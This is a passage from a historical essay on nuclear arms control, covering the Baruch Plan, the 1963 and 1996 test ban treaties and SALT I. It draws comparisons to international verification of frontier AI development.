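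Baruch's order of steps also favoured the United States. *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from the Australian minister H. V. Evatt, quotes Baruch's condition that a control system must first be in "effective operation", with "condign punishments" for violators. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the authority full information only after that condition was met, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy* reported at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources and the United States could withdraw after seeing the results.

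On the timetable, Baruch departed less from the Acheson–Lilienthal report than its admirers sometimes suggest. The consultants had also wanted the Authority to start with raw materials, and Acheson's committee noted that the United States need not stop making bombs at the outset. Barnard and his fellow consultants left the rest of the timetable to negotiators because they thought it might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked.

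Baruch also returned uranium mining and refining to private industry, under the Authority's licence or inspection. This less famous change may have done more damage to verification. Once companies could mine legally, a mine would no longer be a clear sign of danger, and inspectors would again have to find out where the ore went.

### Gromyko's proposal and the sequencing problem

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed the order. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy its stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any stocks. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Two UN committees would handle the exchange of scientific information and compliance, and the veto would remain.

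The Dutch delegate answered with a list of earlier bans that had failed, noting that the major powers had gone on researching gas and bacteriological weapons after the protocol of 1925, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report. In July Gromyko denied that he wanted to leave punishment to national governments alone and said that the Security Council could impose sanctions. But he also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only co-operation could guarantee control, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. Moscow could have vetoed any sanctions against itself.

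Sequencing is a problem because whichever side takes the first step risks being worse off if the other then stops, even when both want to complete the process. Suppose full international control is worth 10 to each country, while the status quo is worth 8 to the United States and 6 to the Soviet Union. The first step is a survey of Soviet mines and atomic plants, which gives the United States intelligence worth 4 and leaves the Soviet Union worse off by the same amount. If the process stops there, the United States has 12, more than the 10 it would get from full control, and the Soviet Union has 2. Soviet leaders can foresee this, so they refuse the survey. Gromyko's proposed sequence shifts the risk to the Americans, who would give up their bombs without knowing what the Soviet Union was building.

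Wallace criticised Baruch's plan because it asked the Soviet Union to disclose its atomic research and its uranium before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. He said that American ignorance of these two things was the only bargaining advantage the Soviet Union had.

Smaller steps can help. If the Soviet Union opened one region at a time, each worth 1 to the Americans, and the Americans handed over facilities worth 1 after each, stopping would never be worth more than 9 to the Americans. Vannevar Bush's plan of November 1945 partly took this approach. Countries would first share basic science, then accept inspections while gradually exchanging information about materials and plants, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. But the things each side had to give up were hard to divide and return. The Soviet Union could not take back a map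 of its uranium deposits after sharing it, and American engineers who had destroyed their bombs would still know how to build more.

### The vote of December 1946

On 30 December the Commission approved the main American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, its report called for a single treaty that banned national atomic weapons, set out the stages of transition and allowed no veto to protect a wilful violator. The Commission could only make recommendations. The next day its chairman sent the report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the Soviet abstention amounted to a refusal.

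The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, had much weaker powers, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts.

### Resistance in Washington

The American armed forces opposed international control because the United States was demobilising, and its smaller army could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that without an enforceable world agreement, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most" atomic weapons. He also tried to replace the consultants with his own advisers, but in March he signed the letter in which Acheson's committee recommended the consultants' report.

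Groves also controlled access to the facts. He usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and he led Truman to expect a long American monopoly. His estimate depended partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which his critics could not examine. The Soviet Union had a bomb four years after Hiroshima. Secrecy also misled the armed forces. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. Zaidi and Dafoe find that nobody in the government, including Truman, had a clear idea of the number in 1946. The officials who insisted on keeping the bomb until controls worked therefore did not know how few bombs the country had.

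Many legislators wanted to protect what they called the atomic secret. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 strengthened their position, and Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have leaked the story. In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon have the bomb.

While the UN talks were going on, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act gave control of the American programme to a civilian commission. It also forbade any exchange of information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared by joint resolution that enforceable international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, a partner in the wartime project. A later treaty could have overridden the Act, but in the meantime American officials had to follow Baruch's order of steps, with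 safeguards before sharing. The fight over the bill also distracted the scientists. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, found that they spent far more energy on civilian control at home than on studying the international plans.

### Resistance in Moscow

In Moscow the main resistance came from Stalin. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, and he objected to foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. His diplomats had little freedom to bargain. Historians believe he did not expect the United States to accept Gromyko's draft, but wanted a propaganda success and perhaps some information about the American programme. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet documents show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible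 or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side. It is therefore hard to say whether any Soviet official argued for accepting international control.

### Could better terms have saved it?

Stalin would have had to admit foreign geologists under the Acheson–Lilienthal report too, so dropping the veto clause from the Baruch Plan would not have removed that obstacle. Baruch is still the easiest person to blame, because he and his advisers preferred no agreement to further concessions. They expected the United States to stay ahead for decades, and some historians doubt that Baruch wanted an agreement at all.

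The sequencing problem explains more, since it would have troubled any American negotiator. But this explanation assumes that both governments wanted to reach the final stage. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the US government was negotiating only for propaganda. Truman had lost interest as he came to think concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy.

The remaining explanation is that no terms could have reconciled the two countries' interests, and Zaidi and Dafoe lean toward this view. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They think success would have required a very different history, for example one in which the two countries had equal military power. They also cite the historian Vladislav Zubok's suggestion that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

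This seems the best explanation for 1946, but the two countries' interests were not fixed. Stalin became more committed to building a bomb after the United States had used one, and nobody knows how he would have answered an offer made in 1944, when Bohr wanted to approach him. Baruch's terms also made it easy for Stalin to refuse. A proposal in which the Americans made a major concession early would have tested whether he would still refuse inspection, and might have made a refusal harder to defend abroad.

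### Atomic energy and AI

*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, treats the plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty, but calls what they give up in arms control "largely symbolic". That description does not fit the Baruch Plan, under which the Soviet Union would have revealed where its uranium was to a country that had bombers and atomic bombs, and the United States would eventually have lost its main military advantage.

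The closest parallel with AI is the order of steps. American proposals to limit Chinese developers while keeping export controls on chips would also require the weaker side to accept restrictions before the stronger side gives up its advantage. Like Groves, companies and agencies with secret knowledge of AI can shape estimates of how far behind a rival is.

But no country has a monopoly on frontier AI. If the American lead over China is only six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, the two countries can exchange things of more nearly equal value at each step, which should make sequencing easier. However, Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country is sure it can strike back. They see no such plateau for AI, so a leader might always expect to gain from staying ahead. Governments in 1946 had also seen what the bomb did to two cities, while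 the worst dangers of AI have only been predicted.

The red-light rule would be harder to apply to frontier AI. Few companies can make the advanced chips it needs, but a large data centre, unlike an unauthorised uranium mine, is not suspicious in itself. Inspectors would need to know what its chips were computing, the sort of question the consultants had tried to avoid. An international authority could avoid it only by owning all the largest computing facilities. It would also have to guard the finished models, because a thief can copy a model without removing the original.

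Those facilities mostly belong to companies. In 1946 the American government owned the country's enrichment plants and reactors, and could have handed them over without buying anyone out. Even so, Baruch protected private mining in an atomic industry that barely existed. Governments that wanted an international monopoly on frontier AI would have to buy or seize the main business of some of the world's richest companies.

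Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The nuclear record only partly supports this. Governments accepted more limited controls after 1946, including the inspections discussed later, but only after the arms race had begun. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

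## The nuclear test bans of 1963 and 1996

After the Baruch Plan failed, the United States still wanted controls in place before any ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In 1957 diplomats from both countries began to discuss a smaller first step, an end to nuclear test explosions. New warheads are hard to develop without tests, and a test ban would not require anyone to hand over mines or reactors. The talks eventually led to two treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 also forbids them underground, but it has never come into force. To win support for each treaty, American presidents offered concessions to the armed services or the weapons laboratories, but the Senate approved only the first.

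Public pressure for a ban came from fear of fallout. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The next year the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, published a report on fallout that critics widely dismissed as a biased defence of testing (Richards and Zavales, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, 1996).

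### How to tell an explosion from an earthquake

Other countries can detect a test in the air from its debris and a test at sea from its sound. If a bomb explodes deep enough underground, the debris stays in the rock, and other countries can detect the test only from its seismic waves. The United States carried out the first fully contained underground test, Rainier, in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

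Seismometers record the waves as movements of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others as rock slips along a fault, so the ground at some stations should first move down. In 1958 this "first motion" was the only sign experts accepted for telling the two apart. It helps only if the first movement stands out from the background noise at several stations. It is also easy to fake, because switching a few wires in a station can make an upward movement look like a downward one. Western experts therefore refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

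Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to design a monitoring system. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events of one kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his proposal.

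That would still leave earthquakes that looked like possible tests, about 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported that December. The experts did not settle who could order a search. The Western side wanted inspectors to visit the site of every suspicious event, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case and every member to have a veto.

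### New data and the "large hole"

The Geneva experts had based their conclusions about underground tests on the Rainier test alone. In October 1958 the United States carried out seven more underground explosions, five of which produced useful seismic signals. American seismologists concluded from these signals that small tests would be considerably harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. American diplomats presented the findings in January 1959. The Soviet government refused for months to discuss them, but sent its experts to a second technical meeting in November.

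Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows how the two delegations drew opposite conclusions from the same recordings. They disagreed about the relation between an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, and its seismic magnitude, M:

- American fit: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet fit: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The American and Soviet formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and diverge for smaller explosions, the kind a cheat was most likely to try. For one kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one gives 4.2. Because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, this gap of about half a point greatly changed the number of earthquakes that inspectors might confuse with a test. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were larger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists eventually estimated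 3,000. The 1958 estimate had been 10,000.

The Soviet scientists got their result partly by leaving out readings they considered unreliable, from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosions. The Americans used all the readings and accused the Soviets of distorting the numbers. The delegations even disagreed about the quality of the standard American seismograph, and Barth found that no scientist on either side departed from their own delegation's position.

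The other new problem was decoupling, or muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong wave. In a big enough cavity, the pressure falls before it reaches the walls, so they spring back instead of being crushed, and the wave is much weaker. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, developed the theory in 1958 at the suggestion of Edward Teller, a weapons physicist who opposed a test ban. They calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton bomb would look like a one-kiloton bomb.

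Soviet scientists rejected the theory, and one suggested that a cavity might strengthen the signal. But Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported arms control, defended it alongside a RAND researcher who had helped develop it and who opposed a ban. Their agreement is good evidence that the Americans were worried about a real possibility. Nobody yet knew whether a country could dig a large enough hole in secret. A joint American and British group recommended studies of the practicality and cost, according to the State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*. When the United States set off a small nuclear explosion in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966, the cavity made the signal about 70 times weaker.

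Later experience supported the optimists about monitoring. Richards and Zavales found that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. The network that the experts recommended in 1958 would have done about ten times better, but governments never built it. But in 1959 officials had data from only a handful of explosions and could not know whether new data would make the estimates more or less favourable. Governments have a similar problem today with estimates of how much computing a country could hide.

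### The laboratories and the science advisers

Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, leaned towards a test ban, while the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opposed one. The AEC depended on its laboratories for technical advice, and a ban would eliminate much of their work. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, both of the Livermore laboratory, tried to weaken objections to fallout by promising a hydrogen bomb that would be 95 percent "clean".

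The AEC also controlled the first information about underground testing. It announced that no station more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away had detected the Rainier test, which made underground tests seem almost impossible to monitor. After other scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska. The new figure was not very reliable either, because the same instrument had picked up many similar signals that day.

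After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee, which gave him expert advice from outside the weapons agencies. Bethe led a panel for the committee's chairman, James Killian, whose members included representatives of the AEC and the Defense Department. In April 1958 the panel reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. It considered the risks of a ban small and warned that the American lead would soon disappear if both countries continued testing.

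Even officials who thought a ban could work did not want to stop testing at once. In 1958, a US government working group judged that the Soviet Union could not greatly improve its weapons through secret tests without a high risk of discovery, except at small yields. But the group also thought the United States should finish that year's test series before stopping, according to its report, which the State Department later published.

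Teller fairly complained that Bethe's panel had not studied deliberate evasion. The panel had also made political judgments, though it had no diplomats. Richards and Zavales see this as a lasting problem in test-ban debates, because experts can estimate how many tests a network would miss, but only politicians can decide how many misses are acceptable. Dulles had hoped to keep the technical and political questions separate, yet his government chose an opponent of the ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman as its delegates to Geneva.

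Killian's advisers accepted the discouraging results of the new tests. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* records that in January 1959 they also convened a panel to find ways of improving the Geneva system without adding manned posts. Around the same time, senior officials discussed how the talks might end. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, one view at the meeting was that a break over controls would look much better to the public than one over the link to wider disarmament. The demand for inspections therefore had some tactical value to people who did not expect an agreement.

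### Seven inspections or three

The three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958, when their diplomats began negotiating in Geneva. According to the National Security Archive (2003), American presidents came under pressure to end the moratorium so that the armed services could test small battlefield weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing first, in September 1961.

By then the argument was about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three, against an American proposal of 20, according to a chronology of the talks in Time. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". Nikita Khrushchev dropped his blanket objection to inspections in a letter to John F. Kennedy on 19 December 1962, and again offered two or three, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns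 50*. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, but neither side would move any further.

A quota matters because inspectors can visit only some of the suspicious events. Suppose a country hides five tests among its unidentified events in a year, inspectors choose events at random, and a visit always reveals a test. With N events and q inspections, the chance that they miss all five is C(N − 5, q) / C(N, q), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance that they find at least one is then:

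| Inspections a year | 20 unidentified events | 100 unidentified events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 14% |
| 7 | 92% | 31% |

Three inspections among 20 events would catch a cheat more often than seven among 100, so better seismology could have been worth more than the four inspections in dispute. Real inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious events, and so would have caught cheats more often than the table shows.

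If the Soviet Union could tolerate three inspections a year, four more probably would not have made it much less secure. Domestic politics probably explains more of the gap than the transparency–security trade-off. Kennedy had to consider the Senate, and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that his own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three because he believed this would satisfy Washington. In his letter to Kennedy, he said that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four. Kennedy replied that Dean had spoken of eight to ten. Khrushchev had used up his influence at home on an offer the Americans then refused, and raising it would have made him look foolish.

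### A treaty without inspections

In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev agreed. Kennedy announced the mission on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to the Soviet Union and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press reprinted the speech. Kennedy's promise gave Khrushchev a concession before the talks began, though the United States could withdraw it at any time.

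Early in July, Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Western governments had long preferred this to an unverified complete ban, according to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections. In 1959, Eisenhower had proposed banning atmospheric tests first, and the Soviet government had refused.

Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a former ambassador whom Khrushchev knew and respected. The talks began on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled a treaty on 25 July. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. Each country could check for other tests with its own aircraft, satellites and instruments. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the negotiators reached a closed deal by excluding the tests that would have required an open one.

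### The Joint Chiefs' safeguards

Kennedy then needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. On 12 August they gave the Senate an assessment in which, according to the State Department's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they had deliberately set aside all their earlier positions on a test ban. They saw military disadvantages in the treaty and made their support conditional on four safeguards, which the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists:

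- an aggressive programme of nuclear tests, which under the treaty had to be underground
- continued support for the weapons laboratories
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better intelligence and better monitoring of foreign tests

These were concessions to the people most able to defeat the treaty. The first two protected the laboratories' work and budgets, and the third reduced the risk of a sudden Soviet withdrawal. The fourth also supported the treaty's aims, because spending on seismology would make a wider ban easier to verify.

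Kennedy accepted the conditions. The heads of the AEC, the Joint Chiefs and the CIA testified for the treaty, Time reported, although Teller testified against it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, after almost three weeks of floor debate, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Twenty-five of the 33 Republicans voted for it. The treaty came into force on 10 October.

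The 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, which had been the public's main complaint. France and China did not sign and went on testing there, France until 1974 and China until 1980. But the treaty did little to slow the development of weapons. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week. The safeguards had committed the United States to underground testing, so Kennedy had secured the limited ban partly through a concession that made a complete ban less likely. Once the laboratories had built their programmes around underground tests, a later president who wanted to end them would have to offer the laboratories something in their place.

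Governments could make the same compromise with frontier AI by restricting only the models companies release, not their internal research. Verification might then improve more slowly than it did after 1963, because underground explosions send seismic waves across borders that other countries can detect without the tester's cooperation, while training runs produce no such signal.

### Stockpile stewardship and the comprehensive ban

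Governments tried again for a complete ban after the Cold War. The United States had carried out its last test in 1992, and negotiations began in Geneva in 1994. This time the laboratories could not keep their underground tests, so they needed another way to find out whether ageing warheads still worked. The Clinton administration offered them the Stockpile Stewardship Program, in which scientists use supercomputer simulations, laboratory experiments and regular examinations of the warheads. In some experiments, they set off explosives around small amounts of plutonium without starting a nuclear chain reaction.

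According to the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards*, Bill Clinton announced a new set of safeguards in August 1995, modelled on those of 1963. The main one was stewardship. He also promised to keep the laboratories strong, maintain the ability to resume testing and improve monitoring. Under the last safeguard, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if his secretaries of defense and energy could no longer vouch for an essential type of warhead.

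The Senate held its main hearings on the treaty only about a week before the vote. The Arms Control Association reported that James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, objected that the ban was permanent while stewardship would not be fully working for another ten years. According to the Congressional Record, he and five other former defense secretaries wrote that confidence in the stockpile "would inevitably decline" without tests. The Joint Chiefs and a group of Nobel laureates in physics supported the treaty, while several former directors of the weapons laboratories opposed it.

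The three serving directors appeared on 7 October with Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, who was confident in the stewardship programme. The directors supported it too but would not guarantee its success. According to the Congressional Record, one senator complained in the debate that Richardson was not a nuclear engineer and that "the experts didn't quite say" what he had said. The directors could damage the treaty without opposing it, because their honest doubts gave undecided senators a reason to vote no.

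On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against, short of the 67 it needed. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* described a mostly party-line vote, with only four Republicans supporting the treaty. Stewardship has since worked better than its critics expected, and American governments have kept certifying the warheads without a test explosion, but senators in 1999 could not have known it would.

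### The 44-state rule and the treaty today

Even a Senate victory would not have brought the treaty into force, because all 44 states listed in the text must ratify it. These are states that had nuclear reactors when the treaty was negotiated. The rule was meant to cover every country able to build a bomb, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected and blocked consensus at the Geneva conference. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which voted to adopt it on 10 September 1996, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. India could no longer block the text, but it could still keep the treaty from entering into force by refusing to ratify it, as could any of the other 43 states.

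By September 2026 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had 179 parties but still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. By not ratifying, the United States and China have each given the other a reason to wait.

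More than 90 percent of the 337 facilities planned for the 1996 treaty's monitoring network are in service, although the treaty is not yet in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that on-site inspections are not available until the treaty comes into force. About 250 experts were practising an inspection in Namibia at the time.

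In February 2026 a State Department official said that China had carried out a secret test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its main test site, citing a tremor of magnitude 2.75 recorded at a station in Kazakhstan. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that he accused China of hiding the test by decoupling, the method RAND had described in 1958. The treaty organisation said its network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that this signal was far below that level. A Norwegian seismologist told NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the waves looked like those of an explosion, but that a weak signal from one station could not settle the matter. China denies the charge. Inspectors might have established what happened, but the United States cannot request an inspection until the treaty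 is in force, which its own Senate has helped to prevent.

In September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). Donald Trump had said late in 2025 that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia answered that it would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to the Associated Press' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Floyd wants the United States, Russia and China to ratify together, which would at least spare each of them from going first. Their leaders did not take up the idea when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for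 it, and they announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Why did side payments work only once?

Kennedy's treaty allowed underground tests, which were what the laboratories most wanted. Clinton's treaty banned them, and he offered the laboratories a substitute programme that nobody could yet show would work. The Joint Chiefs could check within months whether Kennedy's government was testing underground, but senators in 1999 had to accept a permanent ban in return for a programme that needed money from Congress every year. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, which argued against the treaty, pointed out that later presidents and Congresses could abandon the programme.

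The timing of the stewardship funding may also have mattered. Clinton began it years before the vote, and the laboratories would not lose it if the Senate voted no, because they needed it as long as the United States was not testing. In 1963, by contrast, the Chiefs set their conditions while their testimony could still decide the result. But Clinton could hardly have held back the money, since the warheads needed maintenance in the meantime.

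The party vote is the best argument against giving side payments much weight. Three-quarters of Senate Republicans supported Kennedy's treaty, while more than nine in ten opposed Clinton's, only eight months after the Senate had tried him on impeachment charges. Better terms for the laboratories would not have removed that hostility. But partisanship and side payments are partly connected as explanations, because the laboratory directors' doubts gave Republicans a respectable reason to refuse. Clinton needed 19 more votes, nearly all of them from Republicans. If all three directors had said firmly that they could do without testing, some Republicans would have found it harder to vote against the treaty, but probably not 19.

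## SALT I and the back channel, 1969–1972

In November 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), their first serious negotiation over long-range nuclear missiles. The first round, SALT I, ended on 26 May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. Official delegations met in Helsinki and Vienna throughout, but Nixon settled the outline of the deal through a back channel of secret talks between his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

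### What the agreements limited

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles. Each country could defend its capital and one missile field, with 100 interceptors at each site, and in 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. The treaty also banned developing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

The Interim Agreement's freeze on missile launchers was to last five years. On land, the Soviet Union had 1,618 and the United States 1,054. At sea, the Soviet Union could have up to 62 modern missile submarines and the United States 44. The Defense Department's official history attributes the gap to American advantages in accuracy and warheads, which the agreement did not limit.

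Soviet officials at first saw no sense in limiting defences. When the head of the US arms control agency suggested it to a Soviet diplomat over lunch in 1964, the Soviet view was still that defence was moral and offence immoral, according to PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute. The Americans argued that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles to get through them. The costs supported this argument. A Soviet delegate told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the planned American system needed at least three interceptors to stop one missile, and that each interceptor cost as much as the missile. Defending against a missile would therefore cost at least three times as much as adding one.

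Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, disputed the criticism that the treaty limited only weapons neither country wanted. In his own WGBH interview, he said it also covered future types of defence, which might have worked better. He recalled a 1969 intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union could have 12,000 interceptors by 1975, but it ended up with about 100. That comparison probably overstates the treaty's effect, since Soviet leaders might never have built most of the 12,000 given the cost.

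Neither agreement provided for on-site inspection. Each side relied on national technical means, chiefly photographic satellites, which could count missile silos, submarines in the shipyards and the large radars that missile defences needed. These took years to build and were hard to hide. The ABM Treaty forbade each party to interfere with the other's monitoring or to impede it by deliberate concealment, and Garwin and Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting this precedent. The treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise suspicions in private.

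Smith said he would always choose satellites over a reasonable amount of on-site inspection. But satellites were enough partly because the negotiators had set limits on things satellites could see. Satellites couldn't have verified a limit on warheads, because a photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many are on the missile.

### The Kissinger–Dobrynin channel

By late 1970 the talks had stalled over what to limit first. Moscow wanted an agreement on missile defences alone, while Nixon wanted one that also stopped the growth of the Soviet missile force. Some American officials were willing to limit missile defences first, as Moscow wanted.

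On 9 January 1971 Kissinger offered Dobrynin a treaty on defences combined with a freeze on new land-based missiles. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, use Nixon's secret office recordings to trace the negotiations that followed. Soviet leaders accepted the idea in principle in February, were occupied for weeks with a Communist Party congress, and agreed to the main terms in late April. Secretary of State William Rogers, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and Smith did not know the channel existed.

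Nixon and Kissinger wanted secrecy because they blamed the agencies for leaks and feared that officials who favoured compromise would weaken the American position. Nixon also wanted the credit for SALT, which he worried would go to Rogers and Smith. He often mentioned how much John F. Kennedy had gained politically from the 1963 test ban.

The two channels came into conflict in May. At a dinner in Vienna on the 4th, the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semyonov, hinted to Smith that Moscow might combine a treaty on defences with a missile freeze. He went into detail during a five-hour conversation on a boat the following Sunday. The idea closely resembled the offer Kissinger had made to Dobrynin in January, but Smith thought it was a new Soviet proposal and wanted to answer it.

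Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May to complain, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* prints the transcript. He could not tell his colleagues what had happened because, he said, "no one knows I have talked with you." Dobrynin insisted that Semyonov had no authority to make an offer and that the Soviet delegation knew nothing of the channel. Kissinger suspected a trick, though the transcript doesn't show whether he was right.

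Nixon announced the result on 20 May. The two governments would concentrate that year on an agreement to limit missile defences, and "together with" concluding it, they would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. They had not settled which weapons the freeze would cover, when it would begin or how many defence sites each country could keep.

The wording was vague on the point that mattered most to Nixon, whether both sides would negotiate the freeze at the same time as the treaty. Kissinger had wanted the accompanying letter to make clear that they would. Dobrynin warned that another change would take two weeks, so Kissinger accepted a spoken assurance and put his own understanding in a memorandum. Within days the Soviet delegation was arguing that work on the freeze should wait until the treaty was complete.

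Smith, an experienced negotiator, first learned of the deal over breakfast with Kissinger on 19 May. According to his own record, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he pointed out that critics would attack a statement in which two countries had "agreed to agree". He had spotted the problem within minutes and suggested a correction, but it was a day too late to do much about it. Kissinger said he had no room for further changes.

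Smith later claimed that the channel had gained nothing, because the delegations had already been discussing the same deal in October 1970. His claim is doubtful, because in December Moscow formally proposed an agreement on defences alone. The channel probably did get Moscow to accept the link between the two agreements.

### The submarine numbers

Smith blamed the back channel most for a mistake over submarine missiles. Kissinger had told Dobrynin that the United States would accept a freeze with or without them. When the United States then asked to include them, Soviet leaders knew they could refuse without losing the rest of the deal. They agreed to a ceiling of 950 missiles on 62 submarines, well above the American one.

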